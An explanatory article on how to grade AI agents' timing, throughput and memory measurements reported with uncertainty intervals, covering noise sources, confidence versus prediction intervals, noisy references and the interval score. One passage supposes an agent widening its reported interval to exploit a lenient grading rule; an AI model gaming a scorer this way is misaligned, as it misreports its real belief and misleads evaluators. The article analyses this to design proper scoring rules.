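# Scoring timing, throughput and memory measurements reported with uncertainty intervals

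## What does a measured answer with an uncertainty interval claim?

Performance measurement means running a program and recording how long it takes, how many requests it serves per second or how much memory it uses. AI agents (language models that can run commands on a computer) do a lot of it. In *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents had eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs and could run a test repeatedly to see the current runtime. An agent can also be given the measurement itself as the task, such as finding the median time a command takes on a particular machine. It may reply with a point answer, which is a single number with no stated uncertainty. It may give an interval with a nominal level, which is the probability with which the interval should contain the value. Or it may abstain, giving no value because it thinks the machine does not allow a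 reliable one.

These replies are awkward to grade because there is no ordinary answer key. The true value depends on the machine, the build of the program and the conditions, and even when these stay the same, the program rarely takes exactly the same time twice.

### Why one program gives many times

*Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) lists the usual reasons why the same binary with the same input takes different times: background jobs, interrupts (signals that make the processor pause its current work), input and output, the memory address at which the system loads the program, and room temperature, since processors adjust their clock speed to heat. Running time also depends on caches, which are small, fast memories close to the processor, and on a similar store of recently read files that operating systems keep in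 main memory. These are empty on the first run, but by the fortieth they hold most of what the program needs.

Languages such as Java add further causes of variation in timings. *Automated Identification of Performance Changes at Code Level* (2023) names garbage collection, in which the language's runtime reclaims unused memory at unpredictable times, and just-in-time compilation, which translates the program into machine code while it runs and can settle into a different state each time the program starts. Early runs are often unrepresentative for this reason, and careful benchmarkers discard them as warm-up. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark of code optimisation, automates this by repeating a function until the standard deviation of the most recent runs, divided by their mean, falls below a threshold. If the timings have not settled after a maximum number of runs, the procedure reports that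 as its result.

Clock frequency is hard to control. *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold* (2016) notes that modern processors do not always run at the speed the operating system requests. *Analysis and Characterization of Performance Variability for OpenMP Runtime* (2023) logged the frequency of every core during parallel benchmarks on two machines. On one, it could match much of the variation in running time to changes in frequency, even though the machine was already on its "performance" setting. The other showed no clear link. Attempts to reduce interference on a machine can also change the performance being measured. In the 2016 study, some language runtimes became notably slower when three cores were reserved for the benchmarks.

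Other people's jobs on the same machine can also distort timings. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes training a model with rewards for fast code, where load on the shared sandbox (the isolated environment that runs the code) shifted the timings. A worse solution could receive a higher reward than a better one because it ran when the load was low. The timer may also be coarse. If a clock advances in steps of 10 ms, a 4 ms task will register as either 0 or 10 ms, so each reading will be off by 4 or 6 ms.

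To check their scoring, Liu and colleagues ran the 32 unmodified programs on a controlled setup and compared each run with that program's recorded baseline. Every speedup should have been exactly 1. The median was 0.999, but the values ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, so one program appeared to take about 8% longer than its baseline. When the build and runtime settings could change but the source code stayed the same, the molecular-dynamics program GROMACS ran at 0.29 to 2.12 times its baseline speed, a sevenfold range.

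Results are even harder to reproduce on a different machine. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) took three benchmarks in which every task comes with a known code change that makes the program faster. They replayed all 740 changes on four types of Google Cloud machine, three rounds each. The changes that met their benchmark's own standard for a real improvement in all twelve replays numbered 39 of 102 in GSO, 411 of 498 in SWE-fficiency, and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. SWE-Perf's count was so low mainly because its changes had hardly any effect to begin with, so a tiny shift in timing could erase it. These results compare two programs on the same machine, which cancels out much of the machine's overall speed, whereas a raw figure in milliseconds still includes it.

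A grader cannot write down "120 ms" once and mark every later answer against it. A single fresh run is not much better, though *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) points out that two benchmarks of generated code, EffiBench and Mercury, run each program only once per task. The grader has to fix a target quantity, the exact thing the question asks for, such as the median wall-clock time of a stated command on this machine. It then has to measure that quantity itself to get a reference value, which will have some error of its own.

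### Three ranges that look alike

An agent that has timed a command many times can honestly report at least three ranges of very different widths.

A *confidence interval* is a range for the typical value, such as the mean or the median, and shows how precisely the runs so far estimate that value. A *prediction interval* is a range for the next single run. The *observed range* goes from the smallest time seen to the largest. Le Boudec (2019) warns students in the lecture slides *Summarizing Performance Data* not to confuse the confidence interval with the prediction interval.

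Suppose the agent makes 40 runs with a standard deviation s of 10 ms (roughly, the typical distance of a run from the mean), and suppose for the moment that the times follow the symmetrical bell curve. With n runs, the two intervals around the mean extend on either side by

confidence interval: t × s / √n

prediction interval: t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is a multiplier that depends on the nominal level and on n. For 90% and 40 runs it is 1.685. The confidence interval then reaches 2.7 ms either way and the prediction interval 17.1 ms. The ratio between them is √(n + 1), here √41, or about 6.4. The reason is that averaging cancels the scatter of individual runs, while the next run will scatter as much as any other, however many came before it.

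| Runs (s = 10 ms) | Width of 90% confidence interval for the mean | Width of 90% prediction interval | Expected observed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.6 ms | 38.4 ms | 31 ms |
| 40 | 5.3 ms | 34.1 ms | 43 ms |
| 1,000 | 1.0 ms | 32.9 ms | 65 ms |

More runs shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, barely change the prediction interval and widen the observed range. An agent that is asked for the median but reports the observed range will therefore appear less certain the more runs it does.

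For the median, Le Boudec recommends a method that gives both intervals without assuming a bell curve. The median is the 50% quantile, the value that 50% of the times do not exceed. Each run has an even chance of landing below the true median, like a coin toss. In 40 tosses, the chance of fewer than 15 or more than 25 heads is about 8%, so if the agent sorts its 40 times, the interval from the 15th to the 26th contains the true median with a probability of about 92%. For bell-shaped times, that interval is about 7 ms wide. A similar count gives the prediction interval. The 40 sorted times create 41 gaps, including the two open ends, and the next run is equally likely to fall into any of them. It therefore lands between the second smallest and second largest times with probability 37/41, or about 90%, and within the observed range with probability 39/41.

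All of this assumes that the runs are independent draws under unchanging conditions, which is often false. Scherer (2026) gives an example in *How to benchmark*, without dwelling on it. A sorting program took 570 ms when Scherer timed it once. Then hyperfine, a command-line timing tool, ran the same command ten times and printed a mean of 641.2 ± 29.6 ms and a range of 610.6 to 688.0 ms. In the next session of ten runs, it printed a mean of 608.6 ± 17.0 ms.

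The number after "±" in hyperfine's output is the standard deviation, so neither printed range is a confidence interval. The formula above gives 90% confidence intervals of 624 to 658 ms for the first session and 599 to 618 ms for the second, which do not overlap. The single run at 570 ms also lies outside the first session's prediction interval, which starts at 584 ms. Scherer was on a train with the laptop unplugged, and suggests this may have caused the large spread. Whatever the cause, conditions evidently changed between sessions, and ten runs made close together could not show that change.

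Le Boudec describes the general problem. Neighbouring measurements are often similar, so ten of them carry less information than ten independent ones, and the confidence interval comes out too narrow. Averaging many measurements does not necessarily solve this. *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments* (2016) reports that even the means of successive batches of 10,000 measurements did not behave like independent draws from one distribution.

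The answer "112 to 130 ms, at 90%" can be read in two ways. In textbook statistics, the 90% describes the method. Over many uses, 90% of the intervals it produces will contain the true value, and any particular interval either does or does not. A grader can more simply read the answer as a belief, held at nine-to-one odds, that the true value is in the interval. Both readings lead to the same test of calibration, which needs many answers. An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 90 in 100 of its 90% intervals should contain their reference values.

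### Time, throughput and memory

Measured times rarely follow a bell curve. The necessary work sets a minimum time but there is no maximum, so the distribution has a long tail on the right. *Iteration Without Elaboration* (2026) reports query times for several systems that turn questions into database queries. For one of them, over 934 queries, the median was 38.8 seconds, the mean 43.6 and the maximum 546.6. Stalls in the remote service raise the mean but barely change the median, which is a good reason to ask for the median. Rare delays affect the observed range most. *Waiting at the front door* (2026) followed packets through a computer's network software and found that, at one stage, roughly 1 in 10 million took more than 8 ms. Whether the observed range includes such a packet depends mostly on how long one measures.

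Those 934 queries were different questions, however, so part of their spread comes from the questions. For servers that run language models, *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) distinguishes how far latency spreads across the requests of one run from how well a measurement repeats. In one of its configurations, the median wait was 0.52 seconds and the 95% quantile was 12.5 seconds. A server like that might still give nearly the same median in every run, and a narrow interval for the median would then be correct.

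Some distributions have two or more peaks. *Reliable Microservice Tail Latency Prediction via Decoupled Dual-Stream Learning and Gradient Modulation* (2025) found several peaks in each of three test systems and attributes them to different modes of operation. For example, a command might take about 100 ms when its file is in the cache and about 140 ms when it is not, each about half the time. A few runs can then move the median from one peak to the other. An interval that accounts for this has to span the gap, though hardly any run takes 120 ms.

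Throughput is a count divided by a time, so it has the problems of both. A server that handles requests one after another at 120 ms each completes 8.3 per second. The interval from 112 to 130 ms becomes 7.7 to 8.9 per second, with its ends swapped. This conversion works for medians and other quantiles but not for means. Two requests of 100 and 140 ms average 120 ms, which converts to 8.3 per second, but their separate rates of 10 and 7.1 average 8.6. The count is also a whole number, so in a window with 12 requests, one more or less changes the result by 8%.

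Measured throughput also depends on whether the load generator or the server limits the rate. Under light load, the requests completed per second equal the requests sent per second, so the figure doesn't measure the server's limit. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a related problem called coordinated omission, in which the program that generates the load pauses whenever the server stalls. The requests that would have waited longest are never sent, so the recorded latencies are too low.

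A simple program that allocates the same blocks in the same order will often reach the same peak memory, to the byte, on every run. Programs with garbage collection vary more, since the peak depends on when collection happens. When the peak is the same every time, the uncertainty is about which figure the agent read. Peak resident memory is the most physical memory the process occupied at any moment. The heap is the part of memory from which the program allocates space for its own data. The container total covers every process in the container and usually the cached files as well. For one job these might be 480, 310 and 900 MB, each the same on every run. An agent that reads the heap when the question is about peak resident memory can repeat the measurement a hundred times, see no variation, report an interval 1 MB wide and be wrong by 170 MB.

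### An error that repetition does not reveal

The same kind of mistake can happen with time measurements, where it is much harder to spot. Scherer recalls measuring access to a small data structure, which takes only a handful of memory reads. Two implementations that should have performed alike differed by perhaps 10%. The cause was code alignment, which is where the instructions sit relative to the fixed-size blocks in which a processor handles them. Every run of a given binary has the same alignment, so forty runs all contain the same error and the standard deviation stays small. To test for this, Scherer built 16 copies of the program with irrelevant constants added, which moved the code around. Scherer also cites a 2009 paper by Mytkowicz and colleagues in which a different Unix username shifted results by 10%.

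Whether alignment counts as an error depends on the target quantity. If the question is about this binary on this machine, alignment is part of what the agent should measure. If the question is about the program in general, or if the grader compiles its own copy, an interval based only on repeated runs is too narrow. The agent has to widen it by judgement, because the extra width can't be calculated from the standard deviation of those runs.

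### Five answers to one question

Take a command whose true median time on a certain machine is 120 ms, and five agents that each have to report it.

| Answer | Report | Width | Contains 120 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "121 ms" | none | point answer |
| B | "112 to 130 ms", at 90% | 18 ms | yes |
| C | "20 to 700 ms", at 90% | 680 ms | yes |
| D | "100 to 104 ms", at 90% | 4 ms | no, 16 ms too low |
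| E | "cannot measure reliably here" | none | abstention |

B is wider than the 5 to 7 ms that 40 runs with a standard deviation of 10 ms would justify. Its width is about right for five such runs, or for 40 runs plus some allowance for errors that repeating the runs doesn't reveal. D looks as if an agent made many consistent runs of something slightly different, perhaps with every file already in the cache. C is so wide that it would be correct for many commands that nobody had timed.

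Graders usually mark a point answer with a tolerance band, a range around the reference value inside which the answer counts as correct. With a band of plus or minus 10%, here 108 to 132 ms, A is correct. The band does not work well for intervals. If the grader took the midpoint of each, B would pass with 121 ms and D would fail with 102 ms, which seems fair, but C would fail with 360 ms even though it contains the true value. Using the midpoint also ignores the width, which was the reason for asking for an interval.

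Giving a mark to every interval that contains the reference value is worse. B and C would then score the same, and an agent that believed in "112 to 130" could only gain by reporting "20 to 700", or zero to a year. Statisticians want a *proper scoring rule*, under which reporting one's real belief gives the best expected score. For intervals, such a rule penalizes both width and missing the reference value, balanced so that an agent can't expect to gain by reporting a wider or narrower interval than it believes.

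## What value should the interval be compared with?

A grader never has the true median, so it must compare the interval with a measurement, and which answers pass depends on the measurement it chooses. For the command in the running example, whose true median is 120 ms, the grader could time one new run, take the median of many runs, build a range from repeated runs, or look up a figure recorded earlier on another machine.

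### From one fresh run to a recorded figure

Suppose the times for single runs of the command are normally distributed with a mean of 120 ms and a standard deviation of 10 ms. The table gives the chance that each answer is scored as correct. A is scored as correct if it is within 10% of the reference value, and B, C and D are if they contain it. E gives no value to compare.

| Answer | One fresh run | Median of 40 fresh runs | 102 ms, recorded on a faster machine |
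|---|---|---|---|
| A, "121 ms" | 77% | almost 100% | fails |
| B, "112 to 130 ms" | 63% | almost 100% | fails |
| C, "20 to 700 ms" | almost 100% | almost 100% | passes |
| D, "100 to 104 ms" | 3% | almost 0% | passes |

A single fresh run falls outside B more than a third of the time, even though B contains the true median. B estimates the median, which one run estimates poorly. A single run is the right comparison for a prediction interval.

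For means, one formula covers the whole range of cases. If the agent makes n runs and the grader averages m runs under the same conditions, an interval meant to contain the grader's result must extend on either side by

t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

When m = 1, this interval is the prediction interval, and as m grows it shrinks to the confidence interval. If the agent and the grader each make 40 runs and s = 10 ms, the 90% interval is ±3.8 ms, much closer to the confidence interval's ±2.7 ms than to the prediction interval's ±17.1 ms.

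Scientists who replicate studies face the same choice. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, warn them not to mistake a confidence interval for a prediction interval. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* lists a suitable check, which is to compute a prediction interval from the original study, allowing for the replication's sample size, and see whether the new result falls inside it.

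Using the faster machine's figure as the reference reverses the verdicts on B and D. That reference only makes sense if the question is about the faster machine. An agent can't learn how the two machines compare by doing more runs on its own machine.

### CORE-Bench's ranges from three runs

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares a single number from the agent with a reference range set by the grader. Agents rerun the code of 90 published papers and report results such as a model's test accuracy. The researchers ran each paper's code three times themselves, and they count an answer as correct if it lies within the 95% prediction interval calculated from those three results.

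*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a function that calculates such intervals with the standard formula. For three runs at 95%, the multiplier t is 4.30, so the interval extends almost five standard deviations in each direction. For a command that takes 120 ms with a standard deviation of 10 ms, the interval would be about 70 to 170 ms, and an answer could be 40% off and still pass.

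A standard deviation from three runs also varies a lot. If the times follow a bell curve, it will fall between 0.23 and 1.73 times the true value in 90% of cases. The range for this command could therefore be ±11 ms or ±86 ms, depending on which three runs the grader got. With 40 runs, it would be about ±20 ms.

This hardly mattered in CORE-Bench, because only 17 of its 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the others, the three results are identical, so s is zero and the range is a single number, which can exclude correct answers. In the benchmark's hardest version, Nadgir and colleagues found seven tasks with grading errors, where the range didn't allow for tiny numerical differences, rounding or a valid alternative answer. For instance, a program might save an unrounded accuracy to a text file but show the rounded value in a figure, and an agent that copied the number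 from the text file would fail. Nadgir and colleagues fixed this by adding a small tolerance at both ends of the range and accepting unrounded versions of rounded answers. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) also found correct answers marked wrong in CORE-Bench, because the questions don't specify how many significant digits to report.

The same mistake can happen with memory questions. If a program's peak memory is 480.3 MB on every run, a range based on the spread has zero width, and an answer of "480 MB" falls outside it. The grader has to either state the expected rounding or allow for rounded answers.

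Three identical results don't prove that an answer is fixed, either. On one task, the three original runs agreed, but several agents later failed it without any apparent mistake. Nadgir and colleagues ran the script twice more and found that its answer varied. A result that differs in one run out of five will still be the same in three runs about half the time.

A range for single runs is also the wrong thing to compare with an agent's interval for the median. Even with 40 reference runs, the 95% range for the example command would be roughly 99 to 141 ms. D's "100 to 104 ms" fits inside that range because 102 ms is an ordinary time for a single run, even though it is far from the median.

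### What a noisy reference costs

That leaves the median of many fresh runs as the natural value to compare with an interval like B, but the grader's median also has some error.

If an agent's estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, an honest 90% interval extends 1.645σ either side of the estimate, because 90% of values in a normal distribution lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. If the grader had the exact value, 90% of such intervals would contain it.

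Suppose the grader's reference value also has an independent error with standard deviation σ, as it does when the agent and the grader each make 40 runs under the same conditions. The interval contains the reference value if the two errors differ by no more than 1.645σ. The variances of independent errors add, so the difference has variance 2σ² and standard deviation 1.414σ. The limit of 1.645σ is therefore 1.645/1.414 = 1.163 standard deviations of the difference. A bell curve has 75.5% of its values within that distance of its center, so an honest agent that claims 90% coverage appears to achieve only 75.5%.

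At a nominal level of 95%, the same calculation gives 83.4%. *On variation and uncertainty*, citing work by Cumming and colleagues, reports that a 95% confidence interval from a scientific study contains the mean of a same-sized replication about 83% of the time.

If the reference error is k times the agent's error, the limit becomes 1.645/√(1 + k²) standard deviations.

| Grader's runs, compared with the agent's | Reference error ÷ agent's error (k) | Honest 90% intervals that contain the reference |
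|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 0 | 90.0% |
| 16 times as many | 0.25 | 88.9% |
| 4 times as many | 0.5 | 85.9% |
| the same number | 1 | 75.5% |
| a quarter as many | 2 | 53.8% |
| 1 against 40 | 6.3 | 20.3% |

A grader can't tell this apart from overconfidence using coverage alone, because an agent whose intervals are 29% too narrow would also have 75.5% coverage against a perfect reference.

### How far measured references move

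The best evidence on the size of reference errors comes from benchmarks of code speed. In these benchmarks, the grader times the agent's program, usually against another version of it, and scores the improvement. The agent isn't asked to report a measurement, but the evidence on how much a grader's timings change when repeated still applies here.

In Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues froze 173 final programs from two agents and regraded each one twice with the same software. For the median program, the standard deviation of the speedup was about 3% of its mean. Ten programs changed between correct and incorrect. Three had failed to run once, and seven had numerical errors close to the permitted tolerance. The end of an agent's interval is a hard limit like that tolerance, so a small change in the reference value can change the verdict.

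Applying the 3% error in a speedup to a 120 ms timing gives roughly 3.6 ms. This is only a rough guide, because a speedup contains the errors of two timings but cancels some of the slowdowns they share. B's interval corresponds to an error of about 5.5 ms, and honestly reported intervals of that width would contain a reference with a 3.6 ms error 83% of the time. An agent with 40 good runs could honestly report an interval about 6.5 ms wide, but intervals like that would contain the reference only 57% of the time, so a noisy reference most hurts the agents that measure best.

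Timings can vary more on shared hardware, though much depends on what the grader times. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes agents that spent 12 days tuning three small programs for an AI chip they could reach only through a job queue. When the same binary ran again minutes later, the times typically differed by 0.5% for one program, 0.8% for another and 8.5% for the third. The competition's first grader measured one span across both of the chip's processor clusters, so it included the delay between their start times, which changed from run to run. A later grader timed each cluster separately, and the third program's readings then had a standard deviation of only 0.64%. The 8.5% and 0.64% are different statistics, and the software tools changed at the same time, but I would still attribute most of the drop to the new timing window. A question about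 "the running time" should therefore state whether it includes start-up.

Chun also found that for one program, the first of the grader's three runs was the slowest in all 37 submissions checked. Each of the three runs had its own fixed input, so it was impossible to tell whether the order or the input was responsible. Either way, a reference taken from the first run alone would have been too high every time.

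The replays by Chen and colleagues give an idea of the error when a reference comes from another machine. Their four Google Cloud machine types all had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, but used Intel and AMD processors that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. In GSO, the median task's known code change cut the running time by 54.2%, and the median standard deviation over the twelve replays was 3.8 percentage points. A program with both of these values would take 45.8% of its original time, plus or minus 3.8 points, an error of about 8%. For a 120 ms command, that would be 10 ms, as large as the error from a single fresh run. A raw time in milliseconds would normally vary even more between machines.

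SWE-Perf's replays had the smallest spread of the three benchmarks, at 1.4 points, but its known changes beat the original program in all twelve replays on only 48 of 140 tasks, compared with 91 of 102 in GSO and 470 of 498 in SWE-fficiency. The median change in SWE-Perf was 0.03%, about a fortieth of the spread. The same problem would arise for an agent that has to report how many milliseconds a setting saves. The reference error has to be small compared with the saving, not just the total time.

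More runs can't fix a reference that is wrong for other reasons. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* took 1,538 programming tasks that come with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one, and ran both solutions 30 times on an idle desktop computer. The supposedly faster solution was significantly faster in only 94 tasks, or 6.1%. The researchers examined 308 of the other tasks by hand. In 99 of them, the supposedly faster code contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those the two solutions were identical. The other 209 had changes that should help, but the test inputs were too small to show it. In one task, the second solution replaced a slow algorithm with a better one, but both were tested on lists of at most six numbers. A grader of reported measurements should check that the command does enough work for its running time to stand out from start-up time and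 timer error.

### Can the grader repair the comparison?

Making four times as many reference runs as the agent made raises the apparent coverage from 75.5% to 85.9%, and making sixteen times as many raises it to 88.9%. But this assumes that errors average out, and some don't if all the runs are close together in time. Suppose conditions shift all times in a session up or down by an amount with a standard deviation of 5 ms, on top of the 10 ms scatter of single runs. The median of 200 runs in one session then has an error of 5.1 ms. Averaging the medians of five separate sessions of 40 runs each reduces the error to 2.4 ms with the same total number of runs. The spread between the session medians also lets the grader estimate its own error, including the part caused by these shifts.

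If the question is about the machine as it was while the agent worked, later sessions measure something slightly different. The grader could instead alternate its runs with the agent's, so that a slow spell affects both. Liu and colleagues similarly time the original program and the agent's version in turn in the same sandbox. When the agent's and the grader's errors each have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the difference between them has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.5, apparent coverage is back at 90%, but with ρ = 0.8 it is 99%, and well-calibrated intervals look too wide because the comparison cancels the shared part of the error. That is fine if the target quantity includes the slow spell. If the question is about the machine's usual speed, the grader will miss any error it shares with the agent.

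Alternating runs may also fail to produce any correlation. Chun submitted the old and new versions of a program in pairs, one second apart, hoping that noise would affect both. Over 1,354 pairs, the correlation between their errors was −0.001. The job queue was part of the reason, since the two jobs ran at the same time in only 35% of the pairs with known timing. A grader should measure the correlation before relying on it, and should avoid disturbing the agent's runs with its own, which could happen if they change what is in the cache.

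The grader could also ask for an interval for the next run instead of the median. The answer is then compared with the next run itself, so the only reference error is the timer's. But extra runs barely narrow a prediction interval, so careful work hardly improves the score, and mistakes are harder to detect. Suppose D's agent gave a prediction interval of 85 to 119 ms, around its wrong centre of 102 ms. That interval would contain the next run 46% of the time, so the grader would need a fair number of questions to be sure that something was wrong. I'd ask for the next run only when someone cares about a single run, for example to know whether tonight's job will finish by six.

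The grader can also widen the comparison by the known reference error, much as laboratories do when they score each other's measurements. If the agent's interval extends h either way and the reference error has standard deviation σ_r, the interval passes when the reference value is within

√(h² + (1.645σ_r)²)

of its midpoint. For B, with a reference error of 2 ms, the limit moves from 9 to 9.6 ms. When the two errors are equal, honest 90% intervals pass exactly 90% of the time again.

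The widened limit also lets many intervals pass that shouldn't. If an agent reports an interval half as wide as it should be, that interval would contain a perfect reference 59% of the time. When the agent's estimate and the reference have equal errors, the same interval passes the widened limit 81% of the time, and even an interval of zero width would pass 75.5% of the time. With four times as many reference runs, the pass rates fall to 70% for the half-width interval and 54% for the zero-width one, so widening works best when the reference is already precise.

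Adding the two margins, h + 1.645σ_r, is even more lenient, because the agent then passes whenever its 90% interval overlaps the grader's. If the two have equal errors, calibrated intervals pass 98% of the time and intervals half as wide pass 92% of the time, so a badly overconfident agent would look about right.

The multiplier of 1.645 also assumes that the grader's own error is known accurately. If that error is estimated from five session medians, the multiplier should be 2.13. Chun's test for accepting a faster program used 1.64 with only 5 to 11 pairs, so a single test would pass a useless change 7 to 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

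I think the cleanest remedy is to change the question to "Give a 90% interval for the median that the grader will get from 40 runs of this command on this machine." The agent then has to allow for the error in the reference value. If it has also made 40 runs, its interval should be 41% wider than a confidence interval for the true median. An agent that learns from its scores would gradually learn to add the extra width anyway, so it seems better to tell it how many runs the grader will make, and over how many sessions.

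## How does the interval score work?

The interval score adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the reference value. For an interval from l to u at nominal level 1 − α, and a reference value y, the score is

(u − l)

plus (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l

plus (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u

A lower score is better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and 2/α is 20, so each millisecond of width adds 1 ms to the score, and each millisecond by which the reference value falls outside the interval adds 20 ms.

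Statisticians also call the interval score the Winkler score, because Robert Winkler published it in 1972. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also trace it to a 1968 paper by Dunsmore. They multiply the formula by −2α, which makes higher scores better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the literature contains both conventions, though most recent work treats lower as better.

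The five answers score as follows against a reference value of 120 ms. Answer A counts as a zero-width interval, from 121 to 121 ms.

| Answer | Width | Penalty, reference below | Penalty, reference above | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "121 ms" | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 ms |
| B, "112 to 130 ms" | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 ms |
| C, "20 to 700 ms" | 680 | 0 | 0 | 680 ms |
| D, "100 to 104 ms" | 4 | 0 | 320 | 324 ms |
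| E, abstention | none | none | none | none |

B scores slightly better than A, though a point answer within 0.9 ms of the reference would have scored better than B. The formula has no input for E, so a grader has to choose that score separately.

D scores better than C, even though C contains the reference value and D doesn't. D would have to miss by 33.8 ms, about twice as far as it did, to score as badly as C. This seems reasonable if the answer is used for planning, since a figure that is 15% too low is more useful than a range from 20 to 700 ms. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, make a similar case for forecasts of hospital beds, where a near miss still helps a hospital prepare. They accept that a harsher rule may be better where a single badly wrong forecast would do great harm. A grader who wants to penalize misses more heavily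 can also raise the nominal level. If the agents had given the same ranges at 99%, each millisecond of miss would add 200 ms to the score, and D would score 3,204 against C's 680.

The steep penalty also magnifies errors in the reference value. If the grader measured a median of 123 ms, B would still score 18, but A's score would double to 40 and D's would rise to 384.

### Why honest quantiles score best

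Suppose B's agent considers raising the lower end of its interval from 112 to 113 ms. This takes 1 ms off the width but adds up to 20 ms of penalty if the reference value is below the interval. The change improves the expected score if the chance of that is less than 5%. The agent should therefore raise the lower end until it estimates a 5% chance that the reference value is below it. By the same reasoning, it should lower the upper end until it estimates a 5% chance that the reference value is above it.

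Calculus gives the same answer for any nominal level. Let F(x) be the probability, in the agent's belief, that the reference value is at most x, and let f be the density of that belief. The expected score is

u − l + (2/α) ∫ (l − y) f(y) dy + (2/α) ∫ (y − u) f(y) dy

where the first integral covers all y below l and the second all y above u. Its derivatives are

with respect to l: −1 + (2/α) F(l)

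with respect to u: 1 − (2/α) (1 − F(u))

Both first derivatives are zero when F(l) = α/2 and F(u) = 1 − α/2. The second derivatives, (2/α) f(l) and (2/α) f(u), are never negative, and moving one end does not change the derivative for the other, so the expected score is at its minimum there. The best 90% interval to report therefore runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile of the agent's belief, and is called the equal-tailed interval. The belief needs only a finite mean, according to the documentation of *interval_sf*, an R function that computes the score, so it doesn't have to follow a bell curve.

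Gneiting and Raftery mention that Hamill and Wilks, who used an equivalent score for 50% intervals in 1995, found no obvious way to game it. This is because, as the proof shows, an agent can't improve its expected score by reporting anything other than its real quantiles.

The y in this proof is the value that the grader measures, so the agent's quantiles should allow for the error in it.

The interval score is also the sum of two simpler scores, one for each end. The *pinball loss* grades a report x of a single quantile, at level τ. It charges τ × (y − x) if the outcome is above x and (1 − τ) × (x − y) if it is below. For a 95% quantile, an outcome above the report therefore costs 19 times as much per millisecond as one below. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, write the interval score as

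(2/α) × (pinball loss of l at level α/2 + pinball loss of u at level 1 − α/2)

For D, the lower end of 100 ms has a pinball loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, and the upper end of 104 ms has a loss of 0.95 × 16 = 15.2. Multiplying their sum, 16.2, by 20 gives 324, as before.

The penalties on the two sides can also differ. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) give the general form in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*. If the penalty is λ₁ per unit below the interval and λ₂ per unit above it, the best report runs from the 1/λ₁ quantile to the 1 − 1/λ₂ quantile. Unequal penalties could be useful for memory, where too low an upper end may lead someone to start a job that runs out of memory. With penalties of 12.5 below and 50 above, the best report runs from the 8% quantile to the 98% quantile, which is still a 90% interval.

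### What an honest interval can expect to score

Suppose the agent's belief about the reference value is a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The honest interval extends zs on either side of the center, where z is 1.645 at 90%, so its width is 2zs. The average distance by which the reference value exceeds the upper end, counting zero when it doesn't, is

s × (φ(z) − z × α/2)

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, or 0.103 for z = 1.645. Multiplying by 2/α and doubling to include the other side gives an expected penalty of 4sφ(z)/α − 2zs. When the width is added, the 2zs cancels, leaving

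expected score = 4 × s × φ(z) / α

For a normal distribution, the expected score of a correct central 90% interval is 4.13 standard deviations, with 3.29 from width and 0.84 from misses. The expected score is 2.54 standard deviations at 50% and 4.68 at 95%, so a grader can't directly compare scores from different nominal levels.

B's interval corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.5 ms and an expected score of 22.6 ms. Such an interval contains the reference value 90% of the time, scoring 18 ms. The other 10% of the time, it misses by 2.3 ms on average and scores about 64 ms. If the agent holds the same belief but reports a wider or narrower interval around 121 ms, its expected score gets worse.

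| Report | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 ms exactly | 0 | 87.3 | 87.3 ms |
| 121 ± 4.5 ms | 9 | 25.3 | 34.3 ms |
| 121 ± 9 ms (honest) | 18 | 4.6 | 22.6 ms |
| 121 ± 13.5 ms | 27 | 0.5 | 27.5 ms |
| 121 ± 18 ms | 36 | 0.0 | 36.0 ms |

Making an interval half as wide as it should be worsens its expected score about as much as making it twice as wide. An interval that is 10% too wide or too narrow has an expected score only 1 to 2% worse, so a grader would need a lot of questions to notice the difference.

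When the agent's and the grader's errors are independent and equally large, an agent that ignores the grader's error and reports a 90% interval for the true median scores 15% worse on average than one that allows for both errors.

Allen and colleagues simulated the effect of a wrong center on the interval score. They drew 1,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with its own mean and a standard deviation of 1. The correct 90% intervals scored 4.23 on average, close to the theoretical 4.13. Intervals of the same width centered one standard deviation too high or too low scored 6.55. A timing agent's score would worsen by a similar amount if an error that repeated runs don't reveal, such as one caused by code alignment, shifted its estimate by one standard deviation.

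A grader can also ask for several intervals at once. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) scores AI systems that forecast events, and its numeric questions require seven quantiles, which give a median and intervals at 50%, 80% and 90%. The *weighted interval score* takes half the median's absolute error, adds α/2 times each interval score and divides the total by 3.5. For a point answer, this equals the absolute error, so A would score 1 ms. If B's and D's agents had normally distributed beliefs that matched their intervals, B would score 1.3 ms and D 17 ms.

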